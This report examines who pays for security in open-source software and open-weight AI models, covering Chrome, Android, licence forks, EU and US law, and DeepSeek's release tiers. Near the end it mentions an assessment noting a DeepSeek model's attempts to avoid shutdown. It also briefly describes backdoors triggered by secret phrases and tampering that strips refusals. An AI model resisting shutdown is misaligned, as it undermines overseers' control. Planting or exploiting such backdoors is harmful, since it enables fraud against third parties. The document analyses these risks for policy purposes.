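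OpenSSL is weaker evidence about the companies that release models. No single company owned it, so each of the thousands of companies using it could wait for another to pay. A model usually has one releaser, which controls the training and has already spent heavily on it. Google or Alibaba can test its own model for tampering without first setting up an industry fund. Open-source projects controlled by one sponsor are a closer comparison.

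Companies would also respond differently to a failure. The companies that paid for the fund did so after Heartbleed exposed their own systems, whereas fraud committed with a tampered model might cost the releaser and most adopters nothing.

A fund set up after the first disaster would also have much less effect on AI models than the Core Infrastructure Initiative could have on code. A bank that installs the repaired Log4j closes the hole in its own systems, but installing a safer model does nothing to stop a fraudster who kept the old one.

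Developers can patch the programs that run open-weight models like any other software, and adopters want those programs secure because an attacker could use a flaw to steal their data. The weights could also hide a backdoor, as XZ did. Many adopters download versions that strangers have fine-tuned, and a stranger could train a model to behave badly only when it sees a secret phrase. Freund could trace slow logins to particular files and show others what was in them, but someone who suspects a model can examine only billions of numbers that nobody can yet read the way a programmer reads code.

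## Security in open-source projects run by one company

Some open-source projects have one dominant sponsor, much as an AI model has one releaser. Google runs two of the largest: Chromium, the code behind its Chrome browser, and Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones. Google gives both away and earns money when people use them to search, watch videos and buy apps.

Chrome and Android have very different security records. Google sends security fixes directly to Chrome users, but owners of most Android phones have to wait for the manufacturer to release them, and many never get them.

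### Chrome

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) divides the life of a security flaw into five steps. Someone finds the flaw, Google's staff assess it and then write a fix, Google releases an update, and the user restarts Chrome. Google controls the middle three steps and can speed up the other two, because it pays outsiders to look for flaws and Chrome downloads updates automatically.

In 2024, Google received 337 valid reports of Chrome flaws and paid 137 researchers a total of $3.4 million, an average of about $25,000 each (Google, 2025). The largest reward, $100,115, went to a researcher who bypassed MiraclePtr, a defence against a common kind of memory error. Google also began paying for escapes from a new barrier around Chrome's JavaScript engine before it considered the barrier finished. A company releasing an open-weight model could similarly pay outsiders to tamper with the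 model before publishing the weights. Google's rewards have since grown, and in 2025 it paid $250,000 for complete escapes from Chrome's protections, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*.

Google has also accepted slower performance in Chrome, which users might notice, to improve security. Since 2018, Chrome on desktop computers has run different websites in separate processes, which makes it harder for a malicious page to read data from a bank's page in another tab. This increased the browser's memory use by roughly 10 to 13 percent. A sponsor will therefore sometimes accept worse performance for protection that most users can't see, at least when it protects the sponsor's own users.

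All this spending still left a lot of flaws. In 2026 Google built AI agents to search Chrome's code, and one of the flaws they found had been there for more than 13 years. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that two versions of Chrome released in June fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, which fixed 1,036. A single October version fixed another 353, according to Arghire's *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (2026). Despite its money and attention, Google had been missing hundreds of flaws, probably because they were too expensive to find by older methods.

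Unlike most volunteer projects, Google has the staff to deal with so many newly found security flaws, and it uses AI to assess and fix them as well as find them. In July, *Record AI Bug Fixes Push Google To Twice-Weekly Chrome Updates* (Lilly, 2026) reported that Google was moving to two Chrome security updates a week, but TechSpot's *AI is finding so many Chrome security flaws* described this only as a possibility.

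### Android

Google writes a fix for Android, chip makers may add their own changes, the phone's manufacturer adapts it to each model, and a mobile network may test it before customers get it. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025) explains that Google cannot send most fixes directly to every phone.

Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, used data from an app that ran on 20,400 phones and tablets at some point between 2011 and 2015. They checked whether each device's version of Android contained any of 11 known critical flaws. On average, 87.7 percent of the devices they could classify had at least one. Devices received an average of 1.26 updates a year. The 87.7 percent figure measures exposure to attack; nobody knows how many of the devices criminals broke into. The figure also leaves out devices that might have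 received a repair without moving to a version known to be safe.

Thomas and colleagues then scored manufacturers out of 10:

score = 4f + 3u + 6/(1 + eᵐ)

f is the share of devices free of known critical flaws, u is the share running the newest version their manufacturer has shipped, and m is the average number of known flaws the manufacturer hasn't yet fixed on any of its devices. Google's Nexus devices, which got updates directly from Google, did much better than the rest.

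| Devices | f | u | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 5.17 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 2.70 |

Nexus and non-Nexus devices have almost the same m, so for most flaws, at least some non-Nexus devices had received a repair. The two groups differ in how many of the remaining devices ever got it. Google's control over Nexus devices wasn't enough to make them safe, since on average 61 percent of them still had a known critical flaw.

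Phone owners don't seem to have caused most of the delay. Half of the devices of a given model had a new version within 30 days of its first appearance on that model, but a new version took an average of 350 days to reach half of all devices. Thomas and colleagues concluded that manufacturers were the main bottleneck. This conclusion suited Google, which had partly funded the study, as Android Authority's *Study finds 87% of Android devices are insecure* (2015) noted. However, later studies by other researchers also found long delays at manufacturers.

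Thomas and colleagues compared the phone market to Akerlof's market for used cars, because the manufacturer knew whether a phone would get updates and the buyer didn't. A manufacturer also earns most of its money when it sells the phone, so each later update is largely a cost.

### What Google's remedies achieved

Google began publishing monthly lists of Android security fixes in August 2015, which let people see how far behind a phone was. In 2018, the security company SRLabs found that some manufacturers' phones lacked fixes that their stated patch date implied they had. Schlabs and Lell (2020) reported in *The Android patch ecosystem* that the average number of important fixes missing from a version of a phone's software fell from 0.7 in 2018 to below 0.3 in 2019. The time manufacturers took to release 90 percent of their updates also fell, from 44 days to 38.

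Google's largest technical remedy was Project Treble, which arrived with Android 8 in 2017. It separates the core of Android from the code for a phone's particular chips, so that a manufacturer can update the core without waiting for the chip maker. In *Deploying Android Security Updates*, Jones, Yen and colleagues studied 1,953 update announcements from the four largest American mobile networks between August 2015 and December 2019. Updates still took an average of 19 days to reach Treble phones, compared with about 26 for other phones. Treble phones are newer, which could explain part of the gain, although Jones and colleagues found that a model's age made little difference to the delay.

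Manufacturers and networks together still added a median delay of 24 days, which had hardly changed in four years. Treble made updates easier to prepare but gave manufacturers no new reason to send them.

Project Mainline, introduced with Android 10, lets Google fix some parts of the system through its app store without going through manufacturers. In *50 Shades of Support*, Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024) counted 25 such parts and collected 367,000 official update records for 599 devices. One of the researchers works at Google.

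| Manufacturer | Devices studied | Average time between first and last security update | Average delay after Google's monthly list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Pixel) | 20 | Three years of monthly updates promised | None |
| Samsung | 275 | 757 days | 140 days |
| Oppo | 72 | 583 days | 35 days |
| Xiaomi | 223 | 170 days | 32 days |

Samsung's average delay is misleading because the company assigned many early updates in batches years later. From mid-2018, most of its devices had each update within about 70 days. Some of the phones were still receiving updates, so their support periods will grow. But Google's record on its own phones was better than any other manufacturer's. Two years after their last update, phones had an average of 382 known flaws that nobody would repair.

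Business customers seem to get better service. Microsoft, which sells a tool for managing employees' phones, found that most of the 100 phone models its customers used most had an update available in the month of Google's list or the month after. The tool lets an employer set a minimum patch date and identify phones with older patches. Adopters of AI models can't compare tamper resistance as easily, because no date or number reliably measures it.

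In 2025 Google moved most Android security fixes from monthly bulletins to quarterly ones to reduce manufacturers' work. The July bulletin contained no fixes and the September bulletin contained 119. Google also stopped publishing the source code for monthly updates, so most volunteer-made versions of Android could no longer offer them. The change may help owners of cheap phones, but it favours Google's business partners over outsiders who depend on the open code.

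### Willingness to pay or control of delivery?

TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports similar rewards for Chrome ($3.7 million) and for Android and Google's devices ($2.9 million), which suggests that Google did not simply care more about Chrome. Google paid to find and repair Android's flaws, but many of the repairs failed to reach phones.

The comparison between Google's phones and other Android phones is more useful than the one between Chrome and Android, because the sponsor and most of the code are the same. Google delivered security updates quickly to phones that it sold under its own name and could update directly. On other companies' phones, Google had less control and the manufacturer took some of the blame. A sponsor seems to secure free code best when it controls the delivery of updates and poor security hurts its own product.

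Google may instead have been fast because its updates were simpler to deliver. It had 20 Pixel models in the study, whereas Samsung had to prepare about 20,000 variations of each update for different models, countries and networks. Nokia, which doesn't own Android, was also exceptionally fast in Schlabs and Lell's data, and it sold few models and changed Android little. So a company that isn't the sponsor can still deliver updates well if doing so takes little enough work.

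An AI company can fix a model that runs on its own servers, much as Google can update Chrome. It has even less control over weights it has published than Google has over other companies' Android phones, so the case for spending early on safety is stronger than it was for Android. But Google had a better commercial reason to spend, since people with insecure Android phones were still its users.

### When the sponsor changes the terms

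A sponsor that earns its money elsewhere may stop supporting the free product. Sun Microsystems published most of the code of its Solaris operating system as OpenSolaris in 2005, hoping to attract developers and sell more computers. Oracle bought Sun in January 2010 and stopped publishing new Solaris code that August. The project's governing board, which had no power over the company, dissolved itself the same month. Developers at several smaller companies continued the project from the last open version under the name illumos. Oracle kept fixing Solaris for paying customers, but it no longer published the fixes, so illumos could not copy them.

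Open-source licences let anyone copy the code and start a separate project, called a fork. Forks are the main protection against a sponsor that loses interest or demands new terms.

Since 2018, several software companies that built their businesses on open-source code have switched to licences that restricted competitors. They include MongoDB and Redis, which make databases; Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch; and HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers. Redis and Elastic complained that cloud companies profited from their code without contributing enough.

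The new licences probably did not help the companies. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) cites a RedMonk analysis that found no evidence that they affected financial results. Elastic resumed offering an open-source licence in August 2024, and Redis did so in May 2025.

Foster also compared who wrote the code before and after three of these changes. The table counts people who made at least five changes to the code, or ten for Elasticsearch. The "after" figures cover a year, or six months for Redis.

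| Project | Company staff, year before | Company staff, after | Outsiders, year before | Outsiders, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 67 | 65 | 3 | 2 |
| Terraform | 21 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Redis | 6 | 7 | 12 | 0 |

Elastic and HashiCorp lost almost no outside contributors because they had very few. Redis had depended heavily on outsiders, who made 54 percent of the changes in the year before the new licence. Twelve of them made at least five changes that year, and none made that many after the licence changed, although the later period was shorter, which made five changes harder to reach.

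Many of them moved to Valkey, a fork that the Linux Foundation announced eight days after Redis changed its licence. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) reports that 52 people at 13 companies made at least five changes each to Valkey in its first year, and that 22 of them had worked on Redis. OpenTofu, the fork of Terraform, had 31 such people at 11 organisations. None of them had contributed to Terraform, so they had to learn the code while taking responsibility for its security. Amazon forked Elasticsearch as OpenSearch and at first did nearly all the work, but its most active employees wrote 63 percent of the added code in 2023–24, down from 80 percent in the first year.

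These counts don't measure how quickly anyone fixed security flaws, and there is much less evidence on that. HashiCorp promised security fixes for the last open versions of Terraform only until the end of 2023, less than five months after it announced the new licence. After that, anyone who wanted fixes under the old licence had to use the fork.

In October 2025, the security company Wiz described a critical flaw that had been in Redis for about 13 years and that Valkey, a fork of Redis, had inherited. Anyone allowed to run scripts on the database could use the flaw to take over the server. Redis and Valkey both released fixes on October 3. One flaw doesn't establish a general pattern, but this one shows that a fork with enough experienced people can keep up with the original.

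A company that changes its code's licence still needs the code to be secure if it sells products based on it, as MongoDB, Elastic and Redis do. Users face more danger if the sponsor loses interest in the product altogether, because there may then be no company or fork to repair it.

### The projects nobody hears about

Foster counted about 18 projects that companies moved to restrictive licences between 2018 and 2024. Only five had forks that lasted, and these followed decisions by three companies. MongoDB's change led to no fork. Companies that needed the code for their own products backed the forks Valkey and OpenTofu, so the contributor numbers for these two are weak evidence about projects without such users.

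A company can restrict access to an open-source project without changing its licence. Perforce moved development of Puppet, a tool for managing servers, out of public view. Buoyant kept the code of its networking tool Linkerd open but began charging for the stable, ready-to-run versions. Both changes can make it harder for users to get secure software, but a list of licence changes would miss them.

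Among abandoned open-source projects, famous failures are as easy to find as famous successes. Suppose companies abandon 100 projects, of which five continue as successful, well-known forks, five lead to well-known attacks, and 90 attract no attention. Someone who studied only the well-known cases would conclude that half of abandoned projects turn out well, but the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent, depending on the other 90.

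Chrome and Android are also unrepresentative, because few sponsors are as rich as Google or have billions of users to protect. A fairer test would be to pick one-company projects at random from a list made in, say, 2018, and measure how quickly each fixed security flaws in the following years, including projects whose sponsors lost interest. The same method would work for AI safety tools, although most are still too new.

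### Meta's safety tools since April 2026

Meta changed its strategy in April 2026, when it did not release the weights of Muse Spark. Its safety tools are an early test of what a sponsor does after such a change.

The latest major versions of Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall date from April 2025, so the pause in major releases began a year before Muse Spark. Version 2 of Llama Guard came out with Llama 3 in April 2024, version 3 with Llama 3.1 that July, and version 4 with Llama 4 the following April. The longest gap between versions was nine months, but by December 2026 version 4 had been the latest for 20 months. The simplest explanation is that Meta updated Llama Guard when it had a new Llama model to promote.

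Other signs of activity are weak. In March 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to the tools' shared code as February 14 of that year, and 2,926 people had bookmarked the project. By June 2026, bookmarks had risen to about 4,200, according to Meta's GitHub page. The increase shows that developers were still interested in the tools, but not that Meta was still working on them. Meta had archived its code collections for Llama 3 and Code Llama, so nobody could change them, but it had left the safety tools open.

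In August 2026, Meta's online documentation for Llama and the newer Muse models still included *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. Nvidia was also still offering Llama Guard 4, but according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, Nvidia neither owns nor develops it. Customers can therefore get the filter from Nvidia even though Nvidia has not promised to improve it.

There is too little evidence to tell whether Meta has properly maintained the tools since April 2026. Keeping a project page open takes almost no effort, and an open page doesn't show whether anyone is answering reports of faults. As far as is known, Meta has neither committed to supporting the tools for a fixed period nor announced that it will stop. It has released other open models since Muse Spark, so it may still want a filter to go with them.

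The owners of LLM Guard, an unrelated set of filters with a similar name, were clearer. They archived its code on July 9, 2026, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post by Ben at the software vendor Grepture. People can still download and use it, but the original project will get no more fixes. This matters more for a filter than for many other programs, because people keep inventing new ways to trick AI models, and a filter that nobody updates can become less effective.

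LLM Guard's licence lets anyone continue the work in a fork. Replacing a filter is also fairly cheap, and several start-ups and research groups have built competitors to Meta's. If Meta abandoned Llama Guard, the companies behind ROOST could probably maintain a substitute for less than they already spend on moderation.

OpenTofu's developers could start from all of Terraform's source code, but people who download a typical open-weight model get something closer to the finished program, which limits how far they can replace its built-in safeguards. They can fine-tune the weights to refuse more requests. To remove dangerous biology from the original training data, they would have to pay to train the model again, using data that most releasers keep private. Apertus and Olmo are exceptions because their training data is public, so another organisation could train a safer version of either if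 it could pay for the computing.

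## Law, liability and reputation as reasons to pay

If adopters cannot rebuild a model's safeguards, and many would not pay for better ones, pressure on the releaser to improve them has to come from elsewhere. In the earlier example, a built-in safeguard prevented $40 million of harm but left the company $8 million worse off, so a profit-seeking company would adopt the safeguard only if it bore more than a fifth of that harm. Fines, lawsuits, bad publicity and the risk of losing permission to publish can all raise λ, the share of the harm that the company bears.

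### Duties already in force

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law that applies to companies releasing open-weight models. Since August 2025, it has required companies that offer new general-purpose AI models in the EU to write technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements.

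The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret "open source" strictly. A licence that limits use by the number of users does not qualify, which excludes Meta's licence because of its clause about companies with 700 million users. Developers that charge for a model also lose the open-source exemption. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Alibaba published the weights of its Qwen 3.8 "Max" models but, like Moonshot, wanted a share of the revenue from companies that host them. Those terms probably disqualify both companies from the exemption.

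A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption whatever its licence, and the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But a strong model can fall below this threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters used per token, times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, the basis of R1, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or about a third of the threshold. The Commission can still classify such a model as having systemic risk, but this requires a specific decision.

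Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to demonstrate that they meet these duties, although the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It calls for safeguards that, given how the company releases the model, can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. For a company that releases open weights, this comes close to requiring tamper resistance. Since no current method provides that reliably, the company would have to filter the training data, keep a dangerous model closed or persuade the regulator that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

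Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a euro is worth a dollar, a start-up with $100 million in sales could be fined up to $15 million, so the $8 million safeguard would be worthwhile only if the start-up expected a better than even chance of the maximum fine. A company with $400 billion in sales could be fined up to $12 billion, so a chance of one in 1,500 would be enough.

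California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report on each new model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an eighth of the safeguard's cost in the example. Each developer also writes its own plan, and it doesn't violate that plan by skipping tampering tests it never promised to run. The law probably influences developers more through reputation than through fines, because outsiders can compare the plans and ask why one company tests for something that another ignores.

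### Who pays for the damage

Open-weight licences usually disclaim liability. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, provides everything "as is", without any guarantee. Such a clause may stop a bank that accepted the licence from suing over a bad chatbot, but it does not bind people who never accepted it, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using the same model.

The victim would have difficulty proving her case. She would have to find out which model the fraudster used, then convince a court that the releaser was careless and that its carelessness, as well as the fraudster's crime, caused her loss. If victims can identify the model in one case out of ten and win half of those cases, the releaser pays for 5 percent of the harm. It would have to pay for 20 percent before it adopted the safeguard, so courts would have to award four times the actual loss.

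New European rules on product liability apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, and treat software as a product. An injured person can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and a licence cannot take away that right. The rules exclude free software supplied outside commercial activity. This exclusion should protect a hobbyist but may not protect a company that publishes a model to sell cloud computing. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help the pensioner. Courts will have to decide whether a model is defective if a criminal can remove its refusals.

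By December 4, 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. This power matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones because blocking a model achieves little once its weights are public. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

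The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest on liability by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a company's AI agent broke into a supplier's computers without anyone asking it to, the supplier could claim compensation from the developer. Fraud is harder to classify because the fraudster intends it but the developer does not. If the final wording covered only actions that nobody intended, the bill would give developers a strong reason to prevent accidents but a much weaker reason to prevent tampering. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

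### Duties for companies that sell products containing free code

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places most duties on the company that sells a product, even if the product includes open-source code written by volunteers. A company that sells a smart speaker containing OpenSSL will have to check that component, repair security flaws for at least five years in most cases, and share its repairs with the component's maintainers. Most of these duties begin in December 2027, but since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Non-profits that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

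Making every seller responsible for flaws in shared code should reduce the free riding that preceded Heartbleed. Sellers still don't have to pay maintainers, so a project like XZ could still depend on one volunteer. The same approach would make a bank responsible for its own chatbot, but it can't protect people from fraudsters, who sell no product and ignore the rules.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

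Rules for adopters alone can also reduce the safety work that releasers do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a company that builds a general model and a business, such as a bank, that adapts it. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The company and the bank agree how to split the revenue, the company raises the model's safety to a level g, and the bank then raises it to a final level s. Safer products earn more, so revenue equals s. With the other constants set to 1, as in the example that Laufer and colleagues use, the two gain

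company: δs − g²

bank: (1 − δ)s − (s − g)²

Here δ is the company's share of the revenue. The squares make each improvement more expensive than the last.

Suppose the company and the bank split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each finds it worthwhile to add 0.25 to the product's safety, so the final level is 0.50. If the regulator then requires the bank to reach 0.49, the company stops its safety work and the final level falls to 0.49. The company can stop because the bank must reach 0.49 even without its help. The bank would receive 0.245 in revenue and spend 0.240 on safety, which is just enough to keep it in business. The company would receive 0.245 and spend nothing, so its gain would rise from 0.1875 to 0.245.

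| Rule | Company's safety work (g) | Final safety (s) | Company's gain | Bank's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Bank must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Bank must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Company must reach 0.5 and bank must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict safety rule for the bank alone doubles safety, but the company takes all the gain by doing only enough safety work to keep the bank from giving up. Minimum safety levels for both also double safety, and they leave both better off than with no rule. The company and the bank could not reach this result by agreement, because once the company had done its part, the bank would profit by doing less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

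The loss of safety can be larger than 0.01. With an equal split of revenue, the formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the bank alone makes the product less safe. If the company receives only a tenth of the revenue, the harmful range narrows to between 0.475 and 0.5. A releaser that charges nothing for its weights probably receives a small share, so it has less reason to do this kind of safety work, and a weak rule for adopters can reduce that work by less.

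Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule backfires whenever the two share revenue and costs rise in this way. They also find the effect in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety. But in both cases safety earns money, as it does when a bank's chatbot makes fewer mistakes. Tamper resistance that protects only outsiders would earn nothing, so a rule for adopters, whether weak or strict, wouldn't lead the releaser to provide it, and only a rule for the releaser could.

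### How the definition of openness affects what companies publish

The AI Act's exemption gives companies a reason to meet the legal definition of open source. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines when that reason is strong enough for them to do so. A company chooses how open to make its model, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The model legally counts as open at or above a threshold θ. Below θ, the company pays a penalty p, which can represent the cost of the duties that open models avoid.

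Opening the model loses revenue and costs money for documentation and risk management. It also improves the company's reputation and moves the cost of running the model to its users. Rearranged, the formula that Qiu and colleagues derive is that the company opens its model as far as the threshold if

p ≥ θ[A + (δ − ε − c)B]

A is the model's original performance, which also sets the cost of opening it fully. B is its performance after a business has adapted it, which equals revenue. The company's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, the reputational benefit of openness is ε, and c is the cost of running the model. Suppose one unit is $100 million, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.01. If adaptation adds little, so that A and B are the same, the company needs to face at least these penalties:

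| Model's performance | Threshold of 0.3 | Threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $42 million | $83 million |
| 5 | $209 million | $417 million |

The documentation that the AI Act waives would almost certainly cost less than $42 million, so a company is unlikely to publish a valuable model for the exemption alone. The exemption mostly benefits companies that would have published anyway. The formula overstates the cost of publishing because it treats fully opening a model as costing the model's entire revenue. Without that cost, the smallest figure in the table drops to about $12 million, which is still a lot to spend on documentation.

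If the penalty is too low for the threshold, the company pays it and keeps its model closed. If the penalty and the threshold are both too high, the company withdraws the model. Something similar has happened in Europe, where Meta's licences for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 and for Llama 4 exclude people and companies based in the EU. Meta had complained about unpredictable European regulation, though its dispute with regulators was mainly about personal data.

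Qiu and colleagues find that a well-chosen threshold can benefit both the company and the business that adapts its model when the model is weak, but mostly moves money from the company to the business when the model is strong.

A company that opens its model because of the law has no reason to release more than the law requires, so the legal definition of openness matters. Qiu and colleagues cite a Singaporean framework under which developers of open-source models should provide everything needed to retrain them, including the data. The AI Act requires the weights, information about the model and a summary of the training data. A company can qualify under the Act by publishing the weights, which criminals can tamper with, while withholding the data outsiders would need to check how it was filtered. If the law also required the data, outsiders could check more, but some companies would keep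 their weights closed. Qiu and colleagues leave these safety risks out of their calculation and treat openness as generally beneficial, so their results can't show which definition would be safest.

### DeepSeek's release policy

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide whether to release a model's weights. The company repeated its commitment to open weights. However, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026), a model approved for DeepSeek's website and API will now need separate approval before its weights can be released, and the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that release them.

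DeepSeek will turn off the filters that run on its servers when it tests any model it may publish. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the AI. The company then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek makes this comparison separately for each danger, so a model with ordinary overall scores can still face strict conditions if it is unusually good at hacking.

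| Tier | Risk compared with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Further risk analysis, safeguards, possible staged release and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Analysis showing a safety margin below DeepSeek's "red lines", and approval by the committee |

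程 reports that DeepSeek says it will favour safeguards for L2 models that still work after release. These would be built-in safeguards. The company will also record how much a model adds to existing risk and the accumulated total of such additions, which addresses the problem of small increases adding up to a large one.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Some members will therefore judge releases that their own departments want. The committee may also invite outside experts.

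The policy may cost DeepSeek little at first. Concordia AI had found V4 Pro 0813 less capable of serious harm than the best open models, so a similar model would probably fall in L1. The strictest tier, L3, applies once a model matches the best closed ones. Keeping the weights private is also most profitable at that point, so a decision to keep an L3 model closed would be weak evidence of caution.

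L2 is a better test because DeepSeek would normally want to publish a model in this tier quickly for the attention. Such a model beats every open competitor in at least one dangerous area but not the best closed models. DeepSeek could soon have one that does this in hacking. In Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved more tasks than Kimi K3.1 Pro as released. If DeepSeek delayed an L2 model to improve its safeguards while Moonshot published a rival, DeepSeek would clearly have given something up to follow the policy.

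The tiers also move whenever a competitor publishes a model. Suppose DeepSeek's next model solves 85 percent of a set of hacking tasks and the best open model solves 80 percent, which puts DeepSeek's model in L2. If another company publishes a model that solves 90 percent, DeepSeek's unchanged model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. That makes sense if only marginal risk matters, but a series of such releases could make dangerous abilities widely available without any company having to show that its model is below the red lines.

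Outsiders will have trouble checking the strictest decisions. DeepSeek must record the safety margin of an L3 model internally, but has not promised to publish the full analysis. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment and sets no fixed numerical limits. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. A test without server filters is also easier to pass than a tampering evaluation, because the model still has the refusals it learned in training.

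Still, the policy commits DeepSeek to tests that its customers had not demanded. Each model card must list the dangers DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results and explain why the company released the model. If someone later used the model in an attack, journalists could compare that explanation with what happened. Other developers would find it harder to argue that such tests are impractical.

Outside pressure may have contributed to DeepSeek's decision to publish the policy, which came about a week after Concordia AI's assessment drew attention to the model's attempts to avoid shutdown. But a 12-page policy probably took longer than a week to prepare, and DeepSeek had itself commissioned the assessment. The company may have been preparing for regulation in China.

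### Tiered control in China

China's government has encouraged open weights, but it is also considering limits. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-tier scheme that the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed at a Supreme People's Court discussion in May 2026. Developers would register basic models with the authorities. More advanced models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally not publish technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of dangerous abilities, such as working out how to make a biological weapon, that would rule out publishing a model's weights.

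By August, none of this had become law, but the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. A standards body had also published a framework for grading AI risks in September 2025. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework covers the spread of open-source models and the misuse of AI for weapons.

DeepSeek's tiers resemble Chen's, but DeepSeek's are based on how a model's dangerous abilities compare with those of other models, while Chen's depend on how much the technology matters to the state. A government using Chen's scheme might therefore restrict a harmless model because it contains a valuable Chinese invention, or allow one that helps criminals abroad.

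The possibility of such rules could still make companies more careful. Suppose that publishing weights earns a company $200 million over the next few years and that a scandal could lead the government to ban the practice. If the $8 million safeguard lowers the chance of a ban by 5 percentage points, it is worth $10 million to the company, which is more than it costs even if no victim sues. Companies that depend on openness have the most to lose from a ban. A Z.ai manager quoted by Cheung and Wang said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai had to publish its models to enter that market.

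Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop releases whenever it wanted, so it evidently did not consider models such as Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The government may expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, since their models are several months ahead. Webster thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen could change the government's view, partly because the world might blame China. Even then, it could require data filtering or better refusals and still allow publication.

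### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 also started an argument in the United States, where officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On July 22, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. Two days later, OpenAI signed a letter supporting open weights.

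More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They acknowledged that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but said prohibition was the wrong response. In their view, defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses that a closed company might miss.

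Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent company not to sign. In a statement on July 27, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that harmless open-weight models were a public good. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

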